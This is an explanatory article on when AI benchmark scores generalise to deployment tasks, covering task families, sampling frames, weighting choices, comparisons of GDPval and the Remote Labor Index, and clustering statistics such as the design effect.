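# Target populations: when benchmark results can be generalised to deployment tasks

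## Benchmark scores, task families and target populations

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators run a system and count its successes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s. Researchers had promised machine translation and object recognition within months or years to DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much of early AI, and had not delivered. The agency turned to concrete problems, with public data for building models and unseen data for testing them. People now use benchmark scores for much more than research funding, and according to *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), the scores increasingly inform workplace automation policies.

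Suppose that an agent, meaning an AI system that acts through software tools over many steps, succeeds on 72% of the tasks in a benchmark. That figure may also be a fair estimate of its success rate on other tasks of the same sort that nobody ran. Readers usually care about a separate question, which is whether the agent will succeed on 72% of the work that a particular employer gives it. Freiesleben and Zezulka take the strict view that a score alone measures at best how a model performs relative to one evaluation dataset and one concrete problem. In their formula, $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, measurements $M$ of a set of models $F$ support an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$.

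### Tasks and task families

A task is one unit of work with a starting state, instructions and a rule for judging success. In a software benchmark, the starting state might be a copy of a program with a fault in it, the instructions a bug report, and the rule a set of automated tests that the repaired program must pass. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, similarly define the tasks in their largest suite as instructions, starter resources and a scoring function. Changing the rule changes the task. If the rule were that the program's maintainer must accept the repair, some repairs that pass the tests would fail.

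Benchmark tasks often belong to a task family, a group of tasks built from one template, environment or source, whose results tend to be correlated. In one family from the suite that Kwa and colleagues used, each task is to make a crossword puzzle, with a 3x3 grid in one task and a 5x5 grid in the next. They took 97 tasks from that suite, which fell into 46 families, and gave less weight to each task in the large families because performance within a family is correlated. *WorkBench* (2024), a benchmark of office work with tools such as email and a calendar, has 690 tasks, ten generated from each hand-written template. An agent that misuses the calendar on one task may well misuse it on the other nine from the same template, so ten such tasks carry less information than ten unrelated ones, and the number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to the range of work it covers.

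A score also describes a particular system in a particular set-up. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) says evaluators should record the system's name and version, how they accessed it, its settings, its auxiliary tools, and its budget of tokens or queries. For agents, *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) adds the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control logic around the base model) and the stopping rule. A firm that connects the same model to different tools is deploying a system that the benchmark did not test.

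### Samples, frames and target populations

Inferring performance on a body of work from a benchmark has the same structure as predicting a country's vote from an opinion poll. The pollster's target population is the country's voters, as defined by a rule about age and registration. She cannot question them all, so she finds a list of people, called the sampling frame, and questions some of those on it, who form the sample.

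For AI systems, the units are tasks instead of voters. A deployment task is a task the system receives in actual use, under the conditions of that use. The target population is the full set of tasks a claim is about, with the weight each task carries. The inclusion rule is the written rule for whether a task belongs to the target population. The sampling frame is the list or log from which an evaluator can draw tasks, and it may omit part of the target population. In the simplest polls every vote counts once, but tasks have no natural weight, so someone has to choose, for example, whether a ten-minute job and a two-week job count equally or in proportion to their length.

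The best-known failure of a sampling frame is the 1936 poll by the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly, which predicted that Alf Landon would defeat President Roosevelt. Roosevelt won by a landslide. According to Bit by Bit's *Representation*, part of a textbook on social research, the magazine's frame held 10 million people, whose names came mostly from telephone directories and car registration records. Survey researchers call the difference between frame and target population coverage error. Coverage error does no harm if the people missing from the frame resemble those on it. The magazine's frame was unrepresentative despite its size because, as Bit by Bit explains, the people on it were more likely to support Landon than those missing from it.

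In software research, *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories* (2026) defines a sampling frame as the part of the population that a researcher can reach in practice, such as the projects stored in the Software Heritage archive. It treats reasoning from sample to frame and from frame to population as separate steps. A random sample of projects from the archive supports conclusions about the archive, but conclusions about projects outside it need other support.

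Evaluators of AI systems seldom describe all of these choices, but *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026), a comparison of programs that decide which model should handle a request, comes close. One of its sources was WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites. The evaluators hosted two of the sites, a shop and a code-hosting service, and included only tasks that run on exactly one of them. This left 367 tasks, of which they took the first 100 in list order, 66 from the shop and 34 from the code host. Readers can therefore work out what the 100 tasks may represent within WebArena, but the selection procedure does not show how WebArena's 812 tasks relate to people's actual work on the web.

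Many benchmarks have no identifiable sampling frame, because their designers wrote the tasks themselves instead of drawing them from a list. One of the Kwa paper's main authors acknowledged in a note on its limitations, published by METR (2026), the research organisation behind the paper, that the distribution its tasks come from is "not super well-defined". The documentation of *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of 220 tasks from finance, industry, healthcare and public administration, describes the tasks as abstractions of work patterns and disclaims any statistical representation of organisations, occupations or deployments. On that description, its results measure performance only within the task set.

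Keeter and Igielnik, who studied forecasts of the 2014 US House elections for the Pew Research Center, point out that election pollsters must model a population that does not yet exist, the future electorate. A buyer of an AI agent has the same problem, because the tasks that matter are next year's and the only list available is a log of past ones.

### The maintenance-ticket example

In a hypothetical case, a firm wants an agent to handle its software maintenance tickets, which are recorded requests for repairs and changes to its programs. The firm looks at a benchmark with 20 task families of five tasks each. Twelve families consist of bug fixes, and the other eight consist of dependency upgrades, in which the agent updates a program to use a newer version of an external library. The agent solves 72 of the 100 tasks.

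The firm's own tickets include three kinds of task: bug fixes, upgrades, and requests so unclear that whoever takes them on must first ask a colleague what is wanted. The benchmark has no tasks of the third kind. A kind here is a subgroup of the target population defined by recorded features (survey statisticians call it a stratum).

| Kind of task | Benchmark families | Benchmark tasks solved | Share of the firm's tickets | Share of the firm's working hours |
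|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 12 | 48 of 60 | 50% | 25% |
| Dependency upgrades | 8 | 24 of 40 | 30% | 25% |
| Requests that first need clarification | 0 | none tested | 20% | 50% |

The last two columns weight the same tickets differently. A manager who wants to know how many tickets the agent will close should count each ticket equally. If she wants to know how much of her staff's work it could take over, hours are the better weight, and requests that need clarification then make up half of the target population instead of a fifth. Both questions are reasonable, and the choice of weight depends on which one she wants to answer, not on the benchmark.

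Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, found a mismatch between benchmark tasks and real use. They compared SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks derived from reported software issues, with 4,782 sessions in which engineers worked with an agent inside JetBrains programming tools. New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks, but well under half of the messages in sessions with at least three user messages. In the other messages, users asked the agent to explain code, plan, review or run something. The exact shares call for some caution because a language model sorted the messages into types, three such models agreed on only 76.1% of the labels, and sessions of that length were a third of the sample. However, labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

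### Three quantities called accuracy

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that a figure is meant to estimate. Reports of benchmark results often don't state the estimand, and the word "accuracy" is then used for at least three different ones. In the ticket example, any of the three could be reported as "the agent's accuracy".

Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on the fixed set of tasks in the benchmark. In the example, the observed accuracy on 100 tasks is 72%. This figure is uncertain only because the agent is inconsistent, so a second run might produce a slightly different count. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that evaluators can make this uncertainty as small as they like by running enough independent attempts at each task.

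Generalised accuracy is the expected success rate on a wider set of similar tasks, from which the evaluator treats the benchmark's tasks as a sample. Here, the wider set includes similar bug fixes and upgrades that are not in the benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separated generalised accuracy from benchmark accuracy in AI 800-3, which builds a statistical model of evaluations around the two quantities. NIST's *New Report*, which announced that publication, warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy, because the wider claim also has to allow for the luck of which questions went into the benchmark. Repeating the same tasks does not reduce this uncertainty. As Milletarì and Kundu observe, an evaluator who knew the exact probability of success on every tested task would still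 be uncertain about the untested ones. Even if the agent attempted the same 100 tasks a thousand times, the firm would still be unsure how it would do on a twenty-first family of tasks.

Machine learning has an older pair of terms for the same distinction. The empirical error is a model's average error on the items in the evaluation set, and the expected error is its average error over the whole distribution from which those items are assumed to come. Both pairs of terms depend heavily on that assumption. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, accepts that each item can be seen as drawn from a larger possible set, but gives an example of how unusual that set may be. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without calculators, so the examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy. The wider set of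 similar questions then also has convenient numbers. High generalised accuracy on that set is good evidence about performance on exams of that type and weaker evidence about performance on mathematics problems at large. Likewise, the wider set in the ticket example contains more bug fixes and upgrades, but no requests that need a colleague's clarification.

The deployment success rate is the weighted success rate over the target population, judged by the standard that applies in use. For the firm, it is the share of its tickets, weighted as it chooses, that the agent will handle to its satisfaction. The mix of tasks, the working conditions and the test of success may all differ from the benchmark's, and each difference can matter a great deal. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) discusses a medical case in which language models achieved 95% in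 evaluation and 34% in deployment. It attributes 31 percentage points of the gap to assumptions about the task, where the benchmark failed to reproduce the conditions of use, and the other 30 to assumptions about the outcome, where the benchmark's criterion did not track what the decision depended on. Correcting for the tasks alone would have closed only about half the gap in this case, though a single case cannot establish how large such gaps usually are.

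Evaluators can sometimes estimate the deployment success rate more closely by reweighting results they already have. Huang gives the example of two leading submissions to SWE-bench, a benchmark of 500 coding problems in the version he used, with success rates of 0.792 and 0.788. These rates show which submission solved more of the 500 problems. To compare the submissions with each software project behind the problems counted equally, evaluators can reweight the same records, as long as both submissions attempted problems from every project. Reweighting doesn't work when the target gives weight to a group of tasks that a system never attempted, as is the case with the firm's unclear requests.

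### From tested families to the firm's tickets

Inferring the agent's accuracy on the firm's tickets from the 72% takes two steps. The first goes from the 20 tested families to other, similar families of bug fixes and upgrades, and its strength depends on how many families were tested, how much they varied and how the benchmark's designers chose them. The second goes from those similar families to the tickets themselves, which come in the firm's own proportions, concern its own code and have to satisfy its own staff. Evidence for one step doesn't support the other, so a benchmark with 2,000 families of bug fixes and upgrades would give a more reliable estimate of generalised accuracy but leave the relation between those families and the firm's tickets just as uncertain. No tested family resembles the requests that need clarification, so any claim about those requests is an extrapolation,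 a step from tasks like those tested to tasks that arise from a different process or that the agent must do under different conditions.

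## How a target population of deployment tasks is specified

To define a target population such as "our maintenance tickets", a firm has to settle seven matters before it looks at any score: the unit, the inclusion rule, the weights, the operating conditions, the success standard, the system version and the period. Otherwise, two managers could watch the same agent work on the tickets for a month and disagree about whether it had done what the vendor promised, because they counted different things as tickets, or as finished. The US standards institute, NIST, recommends a similar order of work. Its draft guide, as described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), starts with defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, then covers running them.

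### Seven choices for the maintenance tickets

Suppose the vendor claims that its agent "can handle most of your maintenance work". Almost every word of this claim needs a more precise replacement before anyone could show it to be false.

| Element | Vague wording | Wording that someone could test |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A piece of maintenance work | One ticket from opening to closure; a reopened ticket is still the same ticket |
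| Inclusion rule | Maintenance | Every ticket that staff file under "maintenance" for the billing and ordering programs |
| Weights | Most | Each ticket counts once |
| Operating conditions | With normal supervision | The agent can read the code, run the tests and put two questions to whoever filed the ticket |
| Success standard | Handle | A maintainer accepts the change, and nobody reopens the ticket within 30 days |
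| System version | Our agent | A named model version, prompt and set of tools, at no more than $5 per ticket |
| Period | From now on | Tickets that staff open between January and March 2027 |

What counts as one task matters because staff split and merge work. If one customer's complaint becomes three tickets and the agent closes two of them, a manager who counts tickets records two successes out of three, and one who counts complaints records a failure. Published evaluations use very different units. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of freelance work, uses a whole commissioned project as its unit, and these projects took a professional 28.9 hours on average. In O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, a "task" is a recurring duty, such as preparing adjusting journal entries, and has no beginning or end.

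Staff must be able to apply the inclusion rule without knowing how the agent did. Suppose the agent closes 60 of 100 tickets, and the vendor then argues that 25 of the 40 failures were "unsuitable for automation" and should not count. Excluding those 25 raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, and excluding all 40 would raise it to 100%. A rule that excludes unsuitable tickets is acceptable if someone marks them as unsuitable on the day they arrive.

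Operating conditions cover the tools, the context and the human help. "Normal supervision" might mean that an engineer reads every change or that someone glances at a weekly report. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of context in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find the data in the attached files. OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

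The same paper contains a calculation that shows how much human help can change a claim. Let $M$ be the model's time on a task, $R$ the time an expert needs to review the result, $H$ the time the expert would need to do the task alone, and $w$ the probability that the model's work is good enough. An expert who tries the model once, and does the task herself if the result falls short, spends on average

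$$M + R + (1 - w)H.$$

For GPT-5, $H$ was 404 minutes, $R$ was 109 minutes and $w$ was 0.39. The total is about six hours, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast with the model as she would alone. If nobody reviews or redoes the model's work, the model is 90 times as fast as the expert. A vendor who promises that an agent "saves time on tickets" could mean either figure.

A success standard must specify who judges success and when, as well as the criterion. A software fix may pass every test on Monday, but the ticket may be reopened on Friday. A vendor who counts passed tests and a manager who counts tickets that stay closed can then report different success rates for the same month's work. If success is defined only as "handling" a ticket, neither can show that the other is wrong.

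The description of the system version also has to include the prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its files for errors and bad layout, so a firm that installs the agent without the vendor's prompt may not get the vendor's results.

The period matters because some tasks go out of date. Brand and Burnham (2026) estimate in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date now in the past. One of them calls for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, but a model with web access can now look up what happened. Similarly, once the firm replaces its old billing program, tickets about that program's faults will drop out of the target population.

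### What the weights count

Weighting tasks by tickets or by hours gives the firm two different target populations. Weighting them by wages gives a third, which suits a manager who has to cut costs. If the engineers who deal with unclear requests earn 50% more per hour than their colleagues, those requests account for 60% of the wage bill, half of the hours and a fifth of the tickets.

Weighting by possible harm can change the success rate far more. Suppose that 2 tickets in every 100 touch the payment system, and that a bad repair there would cost the firm 100 times as much as a bad repair elsewhere. Those two tickets then carry about two-thirds of the total weight. An agent that fails on both of them and no others would have a success rate of 98% by ticket and about 33% by possible harm. Logs record hours but not harm, so someone has to estimate the harm, and a wrong estimate for a rare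 kind of ticket can largely determine the result. Leaving harm out is also a judgement, since equal weights treat every failure as equally harmful. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time and money saved leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When experts re-examined the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's, they rated about 3% of them catastrophic, a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

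Specifying the work of a whole economy also requires a choice of weights. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) weights American occupations in two ways, by the number of people employed and by that number multiplied by the median salary. Employment weights favour occupations with many workers, however little they earn, while pay weights shift the population towards well-paid fields such as management. A claim that AI can do some percentage of "the work in the economy" has no definite meaning until its author chooses a weighting.

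Changing the weights can also reverse a ranking of systems. Mazeika and colleagues scored the same runs by the share of projects completed and by the dollar value of those projects, out of a possible $143,991. xAI's Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but GPT-5's completed projects were worth more ($1,180 against $858). The percentages amount to five and four successes out of 240 projects, so they are very weak evidence about which model is better.

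### Job analysis and operational profiles

Personnel psychologists faced a version of this problem when employers had to show that a hiring test was relevant to the job, and they solved it with job analysis. An analyst watches people at work, interviews them and their supervisors, and lists the job's tasks. Workers then rate how often they do each task and how much it matters, and the test's designers choose exercises to match the list. A work-sample test matches the list most closely because the candidate does part of the job, such as fixing a faulty program. The US federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978 require a job analysis from any employer who defends a test by arguing that its content represents the job.

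Job analysis yields an inclusion rule and a set of weights. However, inferring job performance from a test score also relies on abilities that people share. An employer can leave "ask a colleague what the request means" out of a programming test because nearly every applicant who can repair the program can also ask the question. The employer can't assume the same of an AI agent. A job analysis made for hiring people may therefore leave out abilities that an evaluator of AI would need to test.

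Software engineers developed a more quantitative method. John Musa, a reliability engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, argued in the early 1990s that testers should start from an operational profile, which lists the operations that users perform with a program and the probability of each. He built the profile in stages, starting with the types of customer, then the types of user, the modes in which the system runs, the functions that users need and finally the operations. Testers then choose test cases in proportion to these probabilities.

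If operation $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all use and fails with probability $f_i$, the program's failure rate per use is

$$F = \sum_i p_i f_i.$$

Suppose an accounting program prints invoices and closes the books at the end of the year. Printing fails once in 10,000 attempts, and closing the books fails once in 10. In an ordinary month, when 99% of the uses are printing, the program fails about 1.1 times per 1,000 uses. In late December, when half the uses are closing the books, the same code fails about 50 times per 1,000. Because each failure rate is correct only for its own pattern of use and would be badly wrong for the other, reliability engineers state that pattern, called the profile, together with the rate.

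Musa's method makes the weights explicit. It also allows for harm, because testers can test a rare but critical operation, such as an emergency shutdown, far more often than its share of use would justify. The method works less well for agents, for two reasons. First, a given program fails at "closing the books" with a fairly stable probability, but "bug fixes" vary widely in difficulty, so the firm has to check whether the benchmark's bug fixes resemble its own. Second, once staff learn that the agent is good at upgrades, they will send it more of them, and the profile the firm measured before buying the agent will no longer be accurate.

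### Lists from which evaluators can draw work

After settling the inclusion rule, evaluators need a sampling frame. The firm can use its ticket log, but the log omits any fault that someone reports by phone and an engineer repairs on the spot. For claims about professions or economies, AI evaluators have mostly used occupational databases, freelance marketplaces and logs of AI use.

O*NET is the best-known occupational database. Its version 30.2 contains 18,796 task statements, each attached to an occupation and many rated for relevance, importance and frequency. Because it shares a classification with the US government's labour statistics, an evaluator can attach employment and wage figures to every occupation. No other frame covers so much work that people have never given to an AI system. However, Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues (2020), in *Does AI Qualify for the Job?*, point out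 that O*NET covers only the United States and describes each occupation as a whole, so it doesn't show differences between people with the same job title. They added two surveys of individual workers, the European Working Conditions Survey and the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, though workers' answers about their own jobs also introduce errors and biases.

O*NET also lists kinds of work rather than specific tasks. An evaluator can pick "prepare adjusting journal entries" at random, but someone then has to write the ledger, the instructions and the marking scheme, and picking the statement at random doesn't make those details typical. Some O*NET entries are also too general to be very useful. Mazeika and colleagues cite the work activity "Read materials to determine needed actions", which fits almost any office job, so including it does not show that a benchmark covers much.

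Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork offer real jobs, with a client's brief, a price and a finished product. They omit most of what employees do, including continuing responsibilities, work with colleagues and anything a company would not send outside. The work that remains is easier to turn into a benchmark because a client had to describe it to a stranger. Weighting the different kinds of work is also a problem. Mazeika and colleagues present freelance work as far less concentrated in software and writing than earlier benchmarks, but they estimated its make-up from the names of Upwork's categories, counting each category once regardless of how many jobs it contained. They concede in an appendix that actual jobs lean more towards software.

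Logs of AI use come closest to a direct record of deployment tasks. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by the O*NET tasks they resemble. In the first report, software development and writing accounted for nearly half of all use. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) covers consumer versions of ChatGPT but not business accounts. By mid-2025, more than 70% of the messages were unrelated to paid work, so an evaluator interested in paid work would first have to discard most of the log.

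Any such log mainly omits work that people don't yet give to AI. People tend to hand over what they expect the system to do well, so the success rate on logged requests will probably be higher than the rate across anyone's whole job. Patwardhan and colleagues call usage data a lagging indicator, and note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They designed GDPval partly to cover work where few people had adopted AI. A log may be the best frame available for a narrower question. If the firm's engineers already send some tickets to an agent, and the firm wants to know whether a newer model would do better on those tickets, the omitted work is outside the target population, so the log doesn't need to include it.

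### How GDPval chose its tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Within each sector, they selected the occupations with the largest total wages that were also "predominantly digital". To decide which occupations qualified as digital, they had a language model label each of an occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not, weighted the labels by relevance, importance and frequency, and kept occupations with a digital share of at least 60%. This produced 44 occupations, with combined earnings of about $3 trillion a year.

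OpenAI then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, accepting fewer than a tenth of applicants. Each professional wrote tasks based on their own work. A task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that the professional produced. The professionals matched their requests to O*NET tasks to keep the range broad. A language model flagged problems, including requests that looked as if they would take only five minutes, and at least three human reviewers checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation, and the published results are based on these.

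GDPval selected occupations by wages but gave each one the same number of tasks, so a plain average counts an occupation with a small payroll as much as one with a huge payroll. Professionals wrote the tasks instead of drawing them from a record of their working days. Reviewers rated the tasks as highly representative, 4.43 out of 5 on average in the full set, which is evidence that such tasks occur. It is weaker evidence that they occur in these proportions, because a reviewer who sees one task at a time cannot tell what is missing from the set. The inclusion rule also excludes tasks that involve physical work, proprietary software, personal data, extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people.

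### How the Remote Labor Index chose its projects

Mazeika and colleagues, of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, started from completed work. They took Upwork's 64 categories and removed those that didn't suit a standardised test. Reasons for removal included physical labour, teamwork, contact with the client, results that take time to appear (as in search-engine optimisation) and products that evaluators could not view in a web browser. This left 43 categories according to the paper's main text, or 45 according to its appendix.

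Next they advertised in the eligible categories and recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who supplied 550 past projects and were paid an average of $41 per project. The researchers added some projects from elsewhere to capture unusual kinds of work. They discarded projects with missing materials or unsuitable formats, removed clients' names and rewrote the briefs in a common layout. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, mostly in fields such as video, computer-aided design, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture.

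The researchers dropped content writing and related categories because AI systems could already do many of those projects, which would therefore "not provide much information". That is sensible for tracking progress, but it makes the inclusion rule depend on what AI can do, and it lowers the score below the success rate on Upwork's work as a whole. Excluding teamwork and client contact may raise the score, if agents are bad at those. Nobody can tell from the benchmark which effect is larger. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the projects are representative because they took about as long as 275 jobs from a random sample of freelancers, but jobs that take equally long can be completely different kinds of work. The freelancers also chose which work to sell, and every project had to have a satisfactory result, so commissions that went wrong are missing.

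### Why one model scores 71% and 2.5%

Both benchmarks compare AI work with a professional's and have results for some of the same models. The newest Remote Labor Index figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the improvement to July 2026 and gives the top score as 16.1% instead of 15.8%, a difference too small to matter here.

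| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| Anthropic models from 2025 | 47.6% (Opus 4.1) | 2.1% (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Top score at the date shown | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |

Brand and Burnham report that graders judged GPT-5.2's GDPval deliverables better than the professional's in 50% of cases and equal in another 21%. On the Remote Labor Index, which also counts both wins and ties as successes, the model succeeded on only one project in 40.

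The scoring rules are too similar to explain much of this. GDPval's graders rank unlabelled deliverables by quality. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index ask whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The second question makes this rule stricter in principle, but most of the professional work had already satisfied a paying client, so few AI deliverables could equal it and still be unacceptable. Deliverables with the failures Mazeika and colleagues describe would lose under either rule. They found 35.7% of the AI deliverables incomplete and 17.6% corrupted, with some in both groups. One kind of failure was an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.

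The choice of judge matters more than the wording of the rule. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about earlier models. On two newer models, it passed far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. Errors of that size are serious for anyone who relies on such a judge, but even a threefold error would raise GPT-5.2's pass rate only from 2.5% to 7.5%.

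Most of the gap therefore probably comes from differences in the work itself. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval's tasks as mostly research and writing, with text or office documents as the product, while the Remote Labor Index consists largely of multimedia projects. AI systems' successes on the Index in 2025 were mainly in audio, images, reports and data visualisations, and the researchers had removed the writing categories where more successes were likely. Brand and Burnham also point to the Index's longer projects, which average 29 hours against GDPval's seven. GDPval win rates fall as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such fall within the Index, so length alone is a poor explanation.

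The set-up also contributed to the gap. In the first round of the Index, agents on the simulated desktop had a default limit of one hour. The newest models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. GPT-5.2 was tested before the latest changes and might have scored somewhat higher with them. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better working conditions. To measure exactly how much each factor contributed to the gap, evaluators would have to grade one set of deliverables under both procedures, with the same tools available for both kinds of work.

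Neither rate measures how often an AI system produces usable work, which is what many employers want to know. When experts re-examined GDPval comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the same proportions hold for all its losses, GPT-5 produced usable work on roughly 80% of the tasks, about twice the rate at which it won. An employer with modest requirements and one who insists on expert quality could therefore reasonably make different decisions from the same results.

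### A four-field record for benchmarks

So far the specification has described the work that a claim is about. To compare it with a benchmark, the firm needs a description of the benchmark in similar terms, and *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* proposes a one-page record for this purpose. It has four fields:

- Represented activity: the work that the benchmark stands for. The paper offers 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis, troubleshooting and record-keeping, which its authors derived from O*NET's task statements.
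- Tested setting: the materials, the tools, the role that the system plays and the point in the workflow where the task starts.
- Required work product: what the work must leave behind for the next person or system, including any record of sources that they need.
- Evaluated result: the part of that product that the scoring actually checks.

Separating the last two fields is the most useful part of the design. In one task from OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents, the system must find military spending figures for 1940 and 1953 and adjust them for inflation. The scoring checks only the final number. A model that remembered the answer, or reached it by luck from the wrong figures, would score as well as one that had read the documents, although OfficeQA Pro is meant to test reasoning grounded in those documents.

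The paper sorts unchecked requirements by where they come from. If the task's instructions or the designers' own claims include a requirement that the scoring doesn't check, the paper calls the omission an evaluation gap, and the designers should add a check or narrow their claims. If the requirement comes only from how such work is usually done in an organisation, the omission is a scope boundary. The score still supports the designers' claims, but not wider conclusions.

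One GDPval task has both a scope boundary and an evaluation gap. The model plays a federal grant manager and must produce a tool for assessing the risk of applicants. In practice, an agency would also need someone to sign off the tool and file it, but neither the task nor OpenAI's claims mention this, so it is a scope boundary. The prompt requires the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the public marking scheme doesn't check this, so it is an evaluation gap. The paper also reports evaluation gaps across a set of software tasks.

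People who fill in the record will not always agree. When a second author independently described three benchmark tasks, the two authors' descriptions matched fully on 7 of the 12 fields and partly on the other 5. After they clarified their definitions, a third author's description matched the agreed version on 10 fields. All three had worked on the same paper, so outsiders would probably agree less often.

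For the bug fixes in the benchmark the firm is considering, the record might list troubleshooting as the activity, a copy of the code and a clear bug report as the setting, a repaired program as the product, and passed tests as the evaluated result. The firm also wants a note in its change log with every repair. If the benchmark's instructions require such a note but the tests don't check for it, the designers have left an evaluation gap. If only the firm requires the note, the benchmark has no such gap, but its score still doesn't show whether the agent will write one. The record has no fields for weights, system version or period, so the firm has to establish those separately before it can compare the benchmark with its own tickets.

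## What tested families show about untested families of the same kind

In the maintenance example, the agent's 72% score on 20 families of tasks estimates its generalised accuracy. If those families resemble a random draw from all the families the designers' method could have produced, ordinary statistical methods can estimate the likely error in that figure. But the usual textbook formula understates this error because it treats the 100 tasks as independent.

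### Why 100 tasks can carry the information of 38

Agents tend to solve or fail tasks from the same family together, so five tasks from one family provide less information than five unrelated tasks. Statisticians measure this tendency with the intraclass correlation, written $\rho$, which is the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same family. It is 0 when those results are no more alike than the results of tasks from different families, and 1 when an agent always solves either all the tasks in a family or none of them. If $\rho = 0.4$ and the average success rate is 72%, an agent that has solved one task in a family has an 83% chance of solving another, compared with 43% for an agent that has failed one.

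Survey researchers have the same difficulty when they interview several people in each village, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. The American statistician Leslie Kish gave the name "design effect" to the factor by which such clustering multiplies the variance of an average. If every family has $m$ tasks, the design effect is

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

The formula comes from adding up the results in one family. If each result has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the family's total is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each, or $m\sigma^2[1 + (m-1)\rho]$. If the tasks were independent, the covariances would be zero and the variance of the total would be $m\sigma^2$.

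The maintenance benchmark has $m = 5$, so if $\rho = 0.4$, the design effect is 2.6 and 100 tasks give about as much information as 38 independent ones. If the 100 tasks were independent, the standard error of the 72% would be 4.5 percentage points and the 95% interval would be about 63–81%. Clustering multiplies the standard error by the square root of 2.6, which widens the interval to about 58–86%.

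This calculation assumes that $\rho$ is 0.4, but an evaluator with the full results doesn't need to assume a value. She can treat the success rates of the 20 families as 20 observations and estimate the standard error by dividing their standard deviation by the square root of 20. If tasks were independent, that standard deviation would be about 20 percentage points. If it is 32 points instead, the standard error is 7.2 points, the same as the formula gives at $\rho = 0.4$.

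The firm also wants a figure for each kind of task, and those figures are much less precise. With the same correlation, the interval for bug fixes runs from about 64% to 96% around the observed 80%. Upgrades have only eight families, so their interval is wider, from about 36% to 84% around 60%. On this evidence, the firm can't be confident that the agent is better at bug fixes than at upgrades.

### More families or more tasks per family

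If the designers have the budget for 100 more tasks, they can add five to each existing family or write 20 new families of five. The table compares these options with some others, keeping the success rate at 72% and $\rho$ at 0.4.

| Families | Tasks per family | Total tasks | Equivalent independent tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 38 | 58–86% |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 43 | 59–85% |
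| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 49 | 59–85% |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 77 | 62–82% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 63–81% |

Doubling the number of families shortens the interval by almost a third, but doubling the tasks in each family barely changes it. With 20 families, adding tasks can never provide more information than $20/0.4 = 50$ independent tasks would. A benchmark of 100 unrelated tasks therefore estimates generalised accuracy more precisely than one with 1,000 tasks in 20 families.

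Cost is the reason to have more than one task per family. A new family may need a new program, a new test environment and a new marking scheme, whereas a variant of an existing task may take an hour. If setting up a family costs $c$ times as much as adding a task to it, the best number of tasks per family for a fixed budget is roughly

$$m = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

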